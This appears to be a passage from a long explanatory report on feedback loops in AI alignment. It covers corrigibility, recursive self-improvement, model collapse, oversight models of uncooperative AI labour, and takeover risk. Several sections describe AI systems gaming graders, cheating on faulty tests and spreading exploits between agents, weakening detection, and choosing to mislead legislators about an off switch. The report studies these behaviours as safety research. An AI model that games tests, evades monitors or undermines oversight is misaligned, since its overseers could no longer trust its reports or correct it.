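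Harms found a separate flaw in CAST's mathematics, which defined a score for the AI to maximise. The formula subtracted the value of outcomes when people's actions matched their real values, as they usually do. An AI could therefore raise its score by making those outcomes terrible. Other researchers had read the proposal without noticing the flaw. Because the flaw is in the target, it would remain even if the AI approached the target smoothly.

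On Doom Debates, Harms and Gillen agreed that corrigibility is a good target but disagreed about whether developers can reach it by finding and patching faults.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) attributes part of the risk to AI systems being rewarded in training for high scores and learning to game the grading.

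This did not retract the basin argument, which describes how approximately corrigible systems would behave and does not predict that developers will build them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while progress accelerates, which still requires them to help make their successors safe.

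Rushing would also narrow the margin in the calculation above. If each generation had time to remove only a twentieth of the misunderstanding instead of a tenth, the largest tolerable new error would fall from 0.025 to 0.0125.

### What the basin argument still needs

The corrigibility argument fairly clearly meets two of the four conditions under which transient growth breaks a stability argument. First, Christiano promises only that corrigibility "eventually leads to aligned behavior", which is a claim about the long run. Second, a peak in resistance could be irreversible, because a capable AI that resists correction may prevent its overseers from restoring it. This second condition can fail for weaker models, which developers can replace, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

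Whether the other two conditions hold is an open question. Byrnes's example shows how a change in understanding could lead to resistance, but nobody appears to have measured how strong this coupling is, or how much new misunderstanding each generation of models introduces.

An invariant of the kind Christiano hoped for would close the gap. In the calculation, one sufficient invariant is that resistance is at most 1 and misunderstanding at most 0.25. If both limits hold in one generation, and each generation adds no more than 0.025 to the misunderstanding, they hold in every later generation. To rely on this, developers would have to detect a misunderstanding of 0.25 in an AI that has accepted every correction so far. If Gillen is right, their tests will have stopped revealing this kind of fault.

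## Recursive self-improvement and training on a model's own output

AI systems that help with AI research make their successors more capable, and those successors can help more. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The best-known fear about it is an intelligence explosion, in which each gain leads to a larger one. A common reassurance is the stability argument that growth fades if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size.

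Fading growth can still be large. Suppose a first improvement adds 0.1 to the logarithm of capability, and each improvement leads to another that is 0.9 times as big. The total is

0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0,

which multiplies capability by e, or about 2.7. With a ratio of 0.99 the total is 10, a 22,000-fold rise, and this loop is also below the threshold. Knowing that the ratio is below 1 therefore says little about how far capability will rise unless someone also knows how far below 1 it is.

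This kind of growth is accumulation in one variable and does not involve non-normal matrices. The gains persist, and the distance to the final level shrinks by a tenth every round.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the ratio from a model of research. Let x be the logarithm of capability, measured by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks. It grows as

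x′(t) = r × f(x(t)) × e^Φ(x(t − τ)).

Here r is the baseline pace of research, f falls as the easier discoveries run out, and Φ is the boost that AI gives to research. The boost arrives after a delay τ because developers must build each improvement into a new system.

The two slopes that matter are the hardening rate σ, which is how fast ln f falls as x rises, and the feedback gain g, which is how fast Φ rises with x. Burtsev writes g as χa, where a is the potential gain and χ is the share of it that survives testing, integration and training.

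Now suppose that a lab moving at speed v gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by ξ. To a linear approximation,

ξ′(t) = −vσξ(t) + vgξ(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the lead because the lab faces harder problems sooner. The second renews it because better AI speeds up research. Without the second term, a lead would fade at rate vσ and so last for 1/(vσ) on average. While it lasts, it produces new lead at rate vg. Each unit of lead therefore produces this much further lead:

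R = vg / (vσ) = χa/σ.

This is the recursive reproduction number, analogous to the number of people one infected person infects. Leads grow if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The speed v cancels, so in this model extra staff or computing power speeds up progress without bringing the loop nearer the threshold. The delay doesn't affect the threshold either, but it limits how fast leads grow above it. With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, a lead takes at least ten months to double.

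A delay does not cause transient growth here, although it could in principle supply the extra variable that such growth needs, as momentum does in an optimiser. When R is below 1, a lead that equals its highest recent value must be shrinking, so it can never exceed that value.

Burtsev simulates the model with several values of a. The simulations include two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, placed 50% and 80% of the way to a fixed limit on capability. The largest R in each row follows from Burtsev's formulas.

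| Potential gain a | Largest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The dates are illustrations, not forecasts, but the differences between rows are informative. Superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier with feedback far below the threshold of R = 1 and 71 years earlier with feedback barely above it, with no abrupt change at the threshold itself.

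In the last three rows, R is above 1 for a time (from the start when a is 6 or 15), then falls towards zero because discoveries get harder near the limit. A small lead would therefore grow for a while and then fade, as in transient growth. But the cause is different, because here the loop is unstable for a time and then becomes stable, which can happen with only one variable.

Real transient growth can appear when several labs learn from one another. Burtsev puts their influences in a matrix and tests whether its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. This test catches cases where each lab alone is below the threshold but the group is above it, though it misses temporary amplification. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.5, and the first also copies the second strongly enough that the matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). The largest eigenvalue is 0.5, below the threshold. But if we ignore delays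 and assume both labs face the same hardening, a lead of 1 at the second lab produces a lead of 1.5 at the first before both fade.

### How close is the loop to the threshold?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it. In their main loop, research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if the loop's strength, adjusted for the rising difficulty of research, exceeds 1.

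They estimate that the loop would reach the threshold only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, so the loop is below the threshold. If the loop's strength is proportional to this percentage, it is about 9/15 = 0.6. If it stayed at 0.6, algorithms would in the long run improve 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as without the loop.

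Cunningham and colleagues find signs that the return has been rising, so it may not stay at its current level. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites an essay in which Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. The essay also describes choosing research problems as a bottleneck.

The share of code or research that AI produces is not the same as the reproduction number. If AI did 25% of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Automating one more percentage point of the work would add about 1.4% to the speed starting from 25%, but 11% starting from 90%. The feedback could therefore strengthen quickly as AI takes over the last human tasks, and a ratio measured this year may be a poor guide to next year's.

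Uneven automation has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run efficiently, than where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. They show how this unevenness produces "growth spurts". If training needs two processes with equal costs and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, however much that process improves. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other process too.

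### Adding alignment error

So far the loop has had no alignment in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each capability step also adds alignment error in proportion to its size, for instance because developers have not yet adapted their tests to the new system. The steps shrink to 0.9 of their size each round, and correction cuts the existing error to 0.7 of its size:

step(next) = 0.9 × step

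error(next) = 0.7 × error + contribution of the latest step

Counting the first step's contribution as 1, the error after n rounds is (0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ)/0.2.

| Round | Step in log capability | Capability, relative to the start | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 1.31 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 1.51 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 1.92 | 1.60 |
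| 15 | 0.023 | 2.21 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 2.41 | 0.60 |

The error peaks in round 5 at 2.1 times the first round's contribution, even though the capability steps that cause it shrink every round. The growth is transient because both eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.7, are below 1. It is the same one-way kind of growth as in the example loop, with the capability step in place of the hidden flaw.

A more capable system may also do more damage with the same error. If damage is proportional to error times capability, the damage per round peaks later, in round 7, at 3.3 times that of the first round.

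The reproduction ratio modestly affects how high the error peaks and strongly affects how long it stays high. Raising the ratio from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the peak from 2.1 to 3.0, but keeps the error above its first-round level until round 123 instead of round 15. At a ratio of exactly 1, the error levels off at 3.3 and never falls. Better correction lowers the peak and shortens it. If each round cut the error to 0.5 of its size instead of 0.7, the original loop would peak at 1.5 in round 3.

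Someone who argues that self-improvement is safe because it fades would have to know how much error each step adds and how fast correction works, and the reproduction ratio doesn't determine either.

### SAHOO and repeated revision

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of error directly in *SAHOO*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The tasks were divided equally among programming, mathematics and truthfulness. After each cycle, the model received a prompt based on the faults in its last answer. The software tracked a Goal Drift Index, which compares each answer with the first one in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. It also checked fixed constraints, such as a ban on invented facts, and estimated the risk that quality would fall back.

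Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The drift index climbed in the early cycles and levelled off by cycles 3 to 5, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. Programming and mathematics had no constraint violations, but truthfulness had 170, more than half of them fabrications. The violations were most frequent in the middle of the run.

That last pattern resembles transient growth, but the paper's figures are too inconsistent to rely on. The text states that 27.5% of tasks converged but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. A figure caption matches the lower percentage, while the results table has 91.0%. The paper also attributes 117 lapses in quality to a single task, although no task ran for more than 20 cycles. The figures therefore don't establish whether most of these loops settled, which a stability argument depends on.

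SAHOO's theoretical result is a contraction in one variable. With μ for the average gain in quality per cycle, expected drift follows

drift(next) = L × drift + L × μ,

and if L is below 1 it approaches Lμ/(1 − L). From a start at zero, drift in this model climbs steadily to its limit and can't overshoot it, because one-variable models with constant coefficients never do. Sahoo and colleagues found, however, that the cheapest gains came in the first few cycles. If μ shrinks from cycle to cycle, it becomes a second variable, and the formula turns into the model of capability steps and alignment error, where the error does overshoot.

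Sahoo and colleagues also assume the contraction without deriving it. They define L as the most that drift can change per unit change in quality. If L were 0.5, a given gain in quality would add at most half as much drift. The formula requires half of the old drift to disappear each cycle, which does not follow from that definition.

A cleaner measurement of convergence comes from Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*. They asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers, then to improve the results, and so on for ten rounds. Under default settings, the average share of the text that changed in round t closely followed

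0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070.

Each edit was about 40% as large as the one before, apart from the constant at the end. With randomness turned off, the model eventually returned every abstract unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. A second model, Gemini, judged ten of these sequences and chose the final version every time.

Shrinking edits show that the text is settling, but not whether the result is good. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation in which repeated revision mostly improved fluency and style, improved accuracy less consistently, and pulled texts towards the reviser's own habits. A small constant rate of editing also matters, because edits of 0.7% a round would add up to 70% of the text over 100 rounds if they didn't cancel out. Gemini also received only the original, the first revision and the tenth, so it would have missed a worse version in between.

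In both experiments, a model revises answers against a fixed standard. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement and found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study it. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the standard by which the system judges improvement, so we can infer little about it from evidence that abstracts settle after three rounds.

### Would an aligned system stay aligned?

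The calculation with capability steps assumed that correction always removes some of the error. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines what happens if correction stops working. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests.

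The proposed mechanism is selection, in which developers correct the misalignment their tests detect and leave the rest, so undetectable misalignment builds up. In the linear theory, this misalignment has an eigenvalue of 1, like the hidden faults in Gillen's argument about corrigibility. If the hypothesis is true, alignment is not a stable fixed point, and transient growth is a secondary concern.

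Clymer and colleagues illustrate this with two simulations. In the first, 10,000 agents became misaligned at different rates and were replaced if caught. Alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because agents that drifted quickly were caught early and slow drifters took their place. When slow drifters were rarer at the outset, much more undetected misalignment built up before drift slowed. In the second simulation, training pushed a model towards alignment whenever a detector found a problem, but each push also made the detector slightly less reliable. Alignment eventually collapsed unless fooling the detector also weakened the model's other abilities enough.

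Clymer and colleagues themselves point out that random changes should disturb hidden misalignment as easily as alignment, which is the obvious weakness of the hypothesis. It holds only if there are many more ways for a model to be secretly misaligned than aligned, and if training leaves open a path from alignment to secret misalignment. Nobody had tested either claim.

They ran a small experiment on the first half of the hypothesis, training two models on ordinary instruction-following data that neither rewarded nor punished alignment. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to mislead legislators who wanted an off switch for AI. Misalignment hardly changed in Llama-3-70B, but it rose and then fell in GPT-4o-mini.

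The GPT-4o-mini result looks like transient growth and contradicts the hypothesis, which predicts a lasting rise. But it is one curve from one model, and Clymer and colleagues could not explain it. Noise or a temporary change in how the model answered such questions would produce the same curve. Repeating the run from several starting points would be a first step towards distinguishing these explanations. Overall, Clymer and colleagues expect the hypothesis to prove false or harmless, though they are less sure about more capable systems.

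### When a model trains on its own output

Training a model on text or images that an earlier version produced creates a tighter feedback loop than revision does, because the model itself changes. This improves the model only if something outside the loop directs the change. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a successor trained to imitate its predecessor perfectly is the same model.

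Real data can do this. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, study a loop that keeps its original real data and adds λ synthetic examples for every real one. Their stability theorem uses three other quantities: ε is the distance between the real data and the best model available, α measures how sharply the fit worsens away from that model, and L measures how much this sharpness can vary between examples. Let

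q = λ(1 + Lε/α).

If q is below ½, the largest singular value of one round's matrix at the best model is at most q/(1 − q), which is below 1.

This is the strict kind of condition, which applies to every round and so rules out transient growth in parameter errors near the best model. At q = 0.4, every small error shrinks by at least a third each round.

Convergence alone would need much less. Write H for the curvature of the loss on real data and F for its curvature on the model's own output. The formula in the proof then amounts to multiplying a small deviation by

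(H + λF)⁻¹λF

in each round. If the best model fits the real data perfectly, F equals H and this is just λ/(1 + λ), the synthetic share of the training data. In general its eigenvalues are all below 1 for any finite λ, so the loop passes the usual test even with a thousand synthetic examples for each real one. But the matrix is usually non-normal, and at large λ the parameters could move away from the best model before they return. The loss on real data would still fall every round, as it does for Adam without momentum. So if there is transient growth here, it is in the parameters and not in how well the model fits.

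These results assume unlimited samples and a starting model that is already good. With finite samples, Bertrand and colleagues prove a second bound that also holds at every round, though only with high probability. Under this bound, the error is at most what remains of the initial error, which shrinks each round, plus the accumulated sampling errors. If each round keeps two thirds of the old error, the accumulated sampling errors are at most about three times the error that one round adds.

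In one set of experiments, an image generator retrained on small photographs of objects stayed stable with up to one synthetic image for every real one. On photographs of faces, it stayed stable only with fewer than one synthetic image for every two real ones. Every model trained only on its own output got steadily worse, which is called model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little real data.

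The simplest case is a bell curve fitted to n samples, then repeatedly refitted to n new samples drawn from the latest fit. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the curve's expected width shrinks towards zero. By their formula, it halves in about 25 rounds with 10 samples per round and in about 275 with 100. The average of the squared width stays constant because a few runs with very wide curves balance the many that collapse, so the process would look stable to someone who monitored only that average.

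Findings on how much real data prevents collapse seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that even 1% makes a qualitative difference, but in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model's output gradually dispersed with 10% fresh data. A simple calculation reconciles them. If a share s of each round's data is real, each round multiplies old errors by 1 − s, and if every round adds the same new error, the total settles at 1/s times that error. Even 1% real data therefore limits the total error, but the limit is 100 times what one round adds, and with 10% it is still ten times.

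*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as more data is added. This is a separate question from whether the training loop is stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, so a stable loop can still count as collapsed.

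Some of the damage is permanent. Suppose one example in 1,000 shows a rare but important behaviour, such as refusing an unusual dangerous request, and each generation trains only on 1,000 samples of the previous generation's output. There is a 37% chance that the first set of samples contains no example of the behaviour. A model that copies the frequencies in its training data will then never produce it, so no later generation can learn it. If the developers had kept the original examples in the training data, the next generation could have relearned the behaviour.

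## Oversight that races against misbehaviour

In most of the loops so far, correction has happened at a fixed rate; for example, developers remove a fifth of the overseer's flaw each round. In practice, someone has to find and repair misbehaviour while AI development keeps producing more. If correction keeps up, it might hold a self-improving AI near an aligned state indefinitely, even if the first version was imperfect.

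### Steering instead of aiming

*Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) argues for this view (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Spacecraft reach Mars because they measure their course and correct it on the way. The author imagines engineers who instead rely on launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Turbulence makes the rocket miss by millions of kilometres, and some scientists conclude that space travel is impossible. The author thinks alignment theorists make the same mistake when they assume an AI needs perfect values before self-improvement begins.

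The argument relies on linear approximation. Even a complicated system behaves almost linearly close to the desired state, so simple controllers work well there. These controllers then keep the system close to that state, so the approximation stays accurate. Developers who start in a sensible place can therefore remain in one, "almost by induction".

The induction has four premises:

1. Sensors: developers have tests that detect most kinds of misalignment and run quickly compared with the pace of self-improvement.
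2. Actuators: they have interventions, such as further training or edits to the model, that between them can correct every kind of deviation.
3. Set-point: they can define the target and measure the distance from it, and each intervention reliably moves the model in the intended direction.
4. Delay: little time passes between a deviation and its correction.

Even if all four premises hold, a stable system can leave the region where the linear approximation works and only then return. The example loop corrects both the flaw and the misbehaviour every round, yet it can magnify a deviation 4.14 times. If the approximation held only up to a size of 1, the induction would be safe only for deviations that start below 0.24. Stronger correction might not help, since it can cause the large excursions that engineers call peaking.

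Suppose misalignment would double every month without correction, and developers correct it in proportion to their latest measurement. By a standard result on delayed feedback, no strength of correction can stabilise this system if the measurement is more than 1.44 months old. The author suggests that developers also respond to the trend in the measurements, which partly compensates for the delay, or pause after each round of self-improvement.

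### Is measurement the real problem?

Readers who commented on the forum version, *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, mostly agreed that feedback would matter, but one doubted that control theory was what AI developers lacked. This commenter argued that engineers need control theory when they can influence a system only through a limited actuator, such as a valve or a thruster, whereas AI developers can change any of a model's parameters directly. On this view, developers lack a reliable measurement of how far the model is from the target, and if they had one, ordinary training could bring the model to it.

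This objection is persuasive for sensors but overstated for actuators. A developer with access to every parameter doesn't necessarily know which change will remove a fault without causing another.

Another reader argued that the rocket analogy misrepresents the pessimists by suggesting that they expect a small initial error to grow from one AI to the next. According to this reader, they expect the first AI to have the wrong goals already, and to accept correction only while it is too weak to do better by resisting. The induction would then have no aligned AI to start from.

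A third objection was that self-improvement happens in finite steps and new capabilities may appear at thresholds, so a controller designed for smooth change could fail at the first large step. Other readers pointed out that nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement, and most of the proposals are in effect plans for learning it.

### A model of two kinds of AI labour

In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, published a mathematical model of whether correction can keep up with misbehaviour. The model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative labour produces systems that support human oversight and tend to pass this trait on to the systems they help build, while uncooperative labour produces systems that undermine oversight and pass on that trait instead. The pools are shares of work, so a single AI system can contribute to both.

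Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. Cooperative labour and people accidentally produce some uncooperative work, at a rate k that EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself, at a rate r relative to cooperative labour. If f is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have learned to fix, the new uncooperative work is

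U = (1 − f) × [k(1 − u + h) + ru].

The uncooperative share moves towards its share of new production:

u′ = γ(U/F − u),

where F is all new production and γ is how quickly new systems replace old ones. The prime means change per unit of growth in the logarithm of AI labour, so the path is the same whether AI labour doubles every month or every year.

Three stocks determine f. Let b be the misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed, s the misbehaviour they have fixed, and e everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see. Then

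b′ = B/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = E/F − e

f = s/(b + s + e).

B is new detection work, which people and cooperative AI supply, and ρ is the rate of repair. E has two parts. One comes from uncooperative labour that works against detection, and the other arises without such effort because larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor. The last term in each equation represents the dilution of old detection work, which covers less as AI labour grows.

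EleutherAI chose starting values by combining published misbehaviour rates with its own judgement. It assumes that developers currently observe misbehaviour in 2.5% of relevant AI work and that they catch half of all misbehaviour, so the true share is 5%. This implies a leakage rate of 6.2%. In the central case, uncooperative labour reproduces itself exactly as well as cooperative labour (r = 1).

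### Where the share settles, and when

In the central case the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, which is consistent with the equations. By then human labour is negligible, and about 19% of misbehaviour is fixed. The bracket in the first equation is 0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.297, and 81% of that, or 0.24, gets through. Filters also destroy a little work, which leaves total production at 0.96. The uncooperative pool therefore gets 0.24/0.96 = 25% of new production, so its share stays the same.

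EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it describes as somewhat arbitrary. It calculated how far each parameter would have to change, with the others held constant, to keep the share below 10%.

| What changes | Change needed to stay below 10% |
|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | about half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative labour | about 30% lower |
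| Monitoring effort | about 3 times higher |
| Rate of repair | about 6 times higher |

Faster repair soon brings diminishing returns, because developers can fix only what they have observed. Even at extremely high repair rates, the share settles at about 8%. Changing only the starting share doesn't affect the long-run result, so the loop is stable in the usual sense, although its equilibrium is bad.

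The path the share takes over time is a separate result from its long-run level. AI labour matches human labour after about a year. In the central case, the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is ten times human labour, and passes 20% more than three and a half years after that. EleutherAI also ran the model with randomly drawn parameters. The share ended below 10% in 35% of these runs, but in many others it rose faster than in the central case. Of the runs that ended above 20%, half had crossed 20% within about 1.4 years of AI labour matching human labour, and a quarter within about five months.

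The central path shows no transient growth, as the share climbs to its plateau without overshooting. But that run keeps every parameter constant, so it does not show how the loop responds to a sudden shock. As a rough illustration, suppose half of the fixes stopped working once the share had reached its plateau. Linearising the same equations there, with the central parameters, suggests that the loop would amplify the shock only mildly, raising the share by about two percentage points over the next three doublings of AI labour. The share would then fall back slowly, taking roughly eight more doublings to lose half of the excess.

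### Rising and falling observations

In one of EleutherAI's simulations, the misbehaviour that developers observe rises and then falls, while the true share keeps rising. The simulation is based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a new AI system is suddenly far less cooperative than its predecessor. EleutherAI represents this as a jump in leakage to 90%. Observed misbehaviour rises at first because the uncooperative labour has not yet had time to weaken detection, and it falls later as detection deteriorates.

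Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true share of misbehaviour rises from 5% to 40% to 90%, while the fraction that developers detect falls from 50% to 40% to 5%. They would observe 2.5%, then 16%, then 4.5%. Developers would be losing control, but the observed figures would look like transient growth followed by recovery. A fall in observed misbehaviour is evidence of recovery only if detection has not weakened.

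Observations still help in less extreme cases. In the random runs, the chance of staying below the 10% line was 60% if observed misbehaviour at parity was no higher than today, and 29% if it was higher. But for every run that stayed below the line, there was another that crossed it, and the observed misbehaviour in the two runs never differed by more than two percentage points.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* argues that deception would corrupt the measurements before it changed the underlying rates of leakage and reproduction. If so, developers could learn more by estimating those rates than by watching the headline figure. They could also run newer tests on older models. EleutherAI predicts that such tests will find more misbehaviour in the same model, and Anthropic's published audit scores for its models support this prediction.

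### How far to trust the 25%

The 25% figure depends on assumptions with little evidence. EleutherAI treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating. Almost none of it is, but EleutherAI expects that to change. If only a tenth were self-propagating, the share would end at about 1.5%. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post by the model's author, reports that a rise of 3–4% in self-propagation instead tips the system into full takeover. The post describes the predictions as "not at all robust".

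The model also keeps leakage, self-propagation and the repair rate constant, assumes that policy never responds to warnings, and leaves out the downsides of false alarms. It is meant for cases where cooperative labour far outweighs uncooperative labour, so it is least reliable in the high-risk region where the central path ends.

Assuming constant rates probably understates the danger of temporary setbacks. In an exploratory test, EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate, and the share of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations. EleutherAI points out that a temporary bad period can lead to a permanent loss of control, while a good one does little to improve safety. The model does not represent permanent loss of control, so even these figures leave out the main harm a bad period can cause.

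The companion post proposes a more modest use for such a model, as the measuring part of a control system. Developers would start from a state they have other reasons to think is safe, and would act if the system drifted into a buffer zone around it. This works only if measurement and response are fast enough that a warning comes before the system leaves the buffer. The proposal is the feedback-control argument with an explicit limit on the path. The buffer would have to be wide enough for transient growth as well as slow drift.

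### Two stocks that feed each other

In EleutherAI's model, gaps in oversight let misbehaviour grow, and misbehaviour widens the gaps. A simpler loop shows when that combination causes transient growth. The numbers are invented. Let m be misbehaviour and g the gap in oversight, each measured as a deviation from equilibrium:

m′ = −m + 4g

g′ = −g + 0.1m

Each stock alone would decay at a rate of 1. The eigenvalues are −1 ± √(4 × 0.1), or −0.37 and −1.63, so every deviation eventually vanishes. But the reactivity is −1 + (4 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05, so some deviations grow at first. If a gap of 1 opens while there is no misbehaviour, misbehaviour rises to a peak of 1.6 at t = 1.2, even though the gap shrinks throughout.

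For any positive couplings a and c in place of 4 and 0.1, the eigenvalues are −1 ± √(ac) and the reactivity is −1 + (a + c)/2. This gives two separate conditions:

- The loop is stable if √(ac) < 1.
- No deviation ever grows if (a + c)/2 ≤ 1.

The first condition involves the geometric mean of the couplings, and the second involves their ordinary average. The average is never smaller than the geometric mean and equals it only when a = c. A stable loop with equal couplings therefore cannot amplify anything. Unequal couplings leave a range in which the loop is stable but reactive, and this range widens as the couplings become more unequal. If the two stocks decay at different rates, p and q, the conditions become ac < pq and (a + c)² ≤ 4pq.

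In the next table the product of the couplings is always 0.4, so all four loops have the same eigenvalues.

| Effect of gap on misbehaviour | Effect of misbehaviour on gap | Reactivity | Peak misbehaviour after a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 19.0 | 15.9 |

The second loop is non-normal but not reactive, so its deviations always shrink, though not necessarily at the rate the eigenvalues suggest, as *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) notes. Further down the table, the peak has no upper limit. Similarly, Broda and colleagues describe two-variable population models in which the population can grow arbitrarily large before dying out.

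Weakening the feedback from misbehaviour to oversight may therefore make a loop stable but not safe. If developers cut c from 0.4 to 0.1 but allow a to rise from 1 to 4, the eigenvalues stay the same and the peak quadruples.

Epidemiologists make the same distinction. African horse sickness spreads from horses to biting insects and back. *Transmission and Control of African Horse Sickness in The Netherlands* defines its reproduction number as the geometric mean of the two transmission steps. If each infected horse infected four insects on average, and each infected insect infected 0.1 horses, the reproduction number would be 0.63. The disease would eventually die out, but a single infected horse would first lead to four infected insects.

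*Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases* warns that a large temporary epidemic is possible even when the reproduction number is below 1, and that it might kill many people. *Data-Driven Modeling to Assess Receptivity for Rift Valley Fever Virus* therefore calculates a second threshold, epidemicity, alongside the reproduction number.

Misbehaviour and gaps in oversight have no common unit, unlike infections, which epidemiologists can count. The reactivity therefore depends on the units chosen, as in the predator–prey model, although the harm that a given gap causes does not depend on them.

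### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments on groups of AI agents have begun to measure couplings of this kind. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents from treating test inputs specially and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

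When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect depended on the model. All 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test even after seeing an accepted cheat.

These experiments also show that accurate detection is not enough to prevent cheating. In one, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Timing also mattered. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

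*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar case in which nobody had planted a cheat. One of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop it.

To study how cheating spreads over several rounds, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents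 posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

Cheating clearly spread, but this does not establish transient growth, which also requires that the deviation would eventually vanish. The networks had no period in which the planted agent stopped cheating, so nobody could see whether the rest would have recovered. Two invented models with opposite implications fit the reported figures:

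| Model | First round | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating grows by 40% each round | 11% | 15% | 22% | 30% |
| Three quarters of cheating persists, and each round adds 11 points | 11% | 19% | 25% | 30% |

Neither model contains transient growth. In the first, the honest state is unstable, and cheating would keep growing until no agents were left to influence. In the second, the honest state is stable, and cheating would level off at 44% while the source continued and fade if the source stopped.

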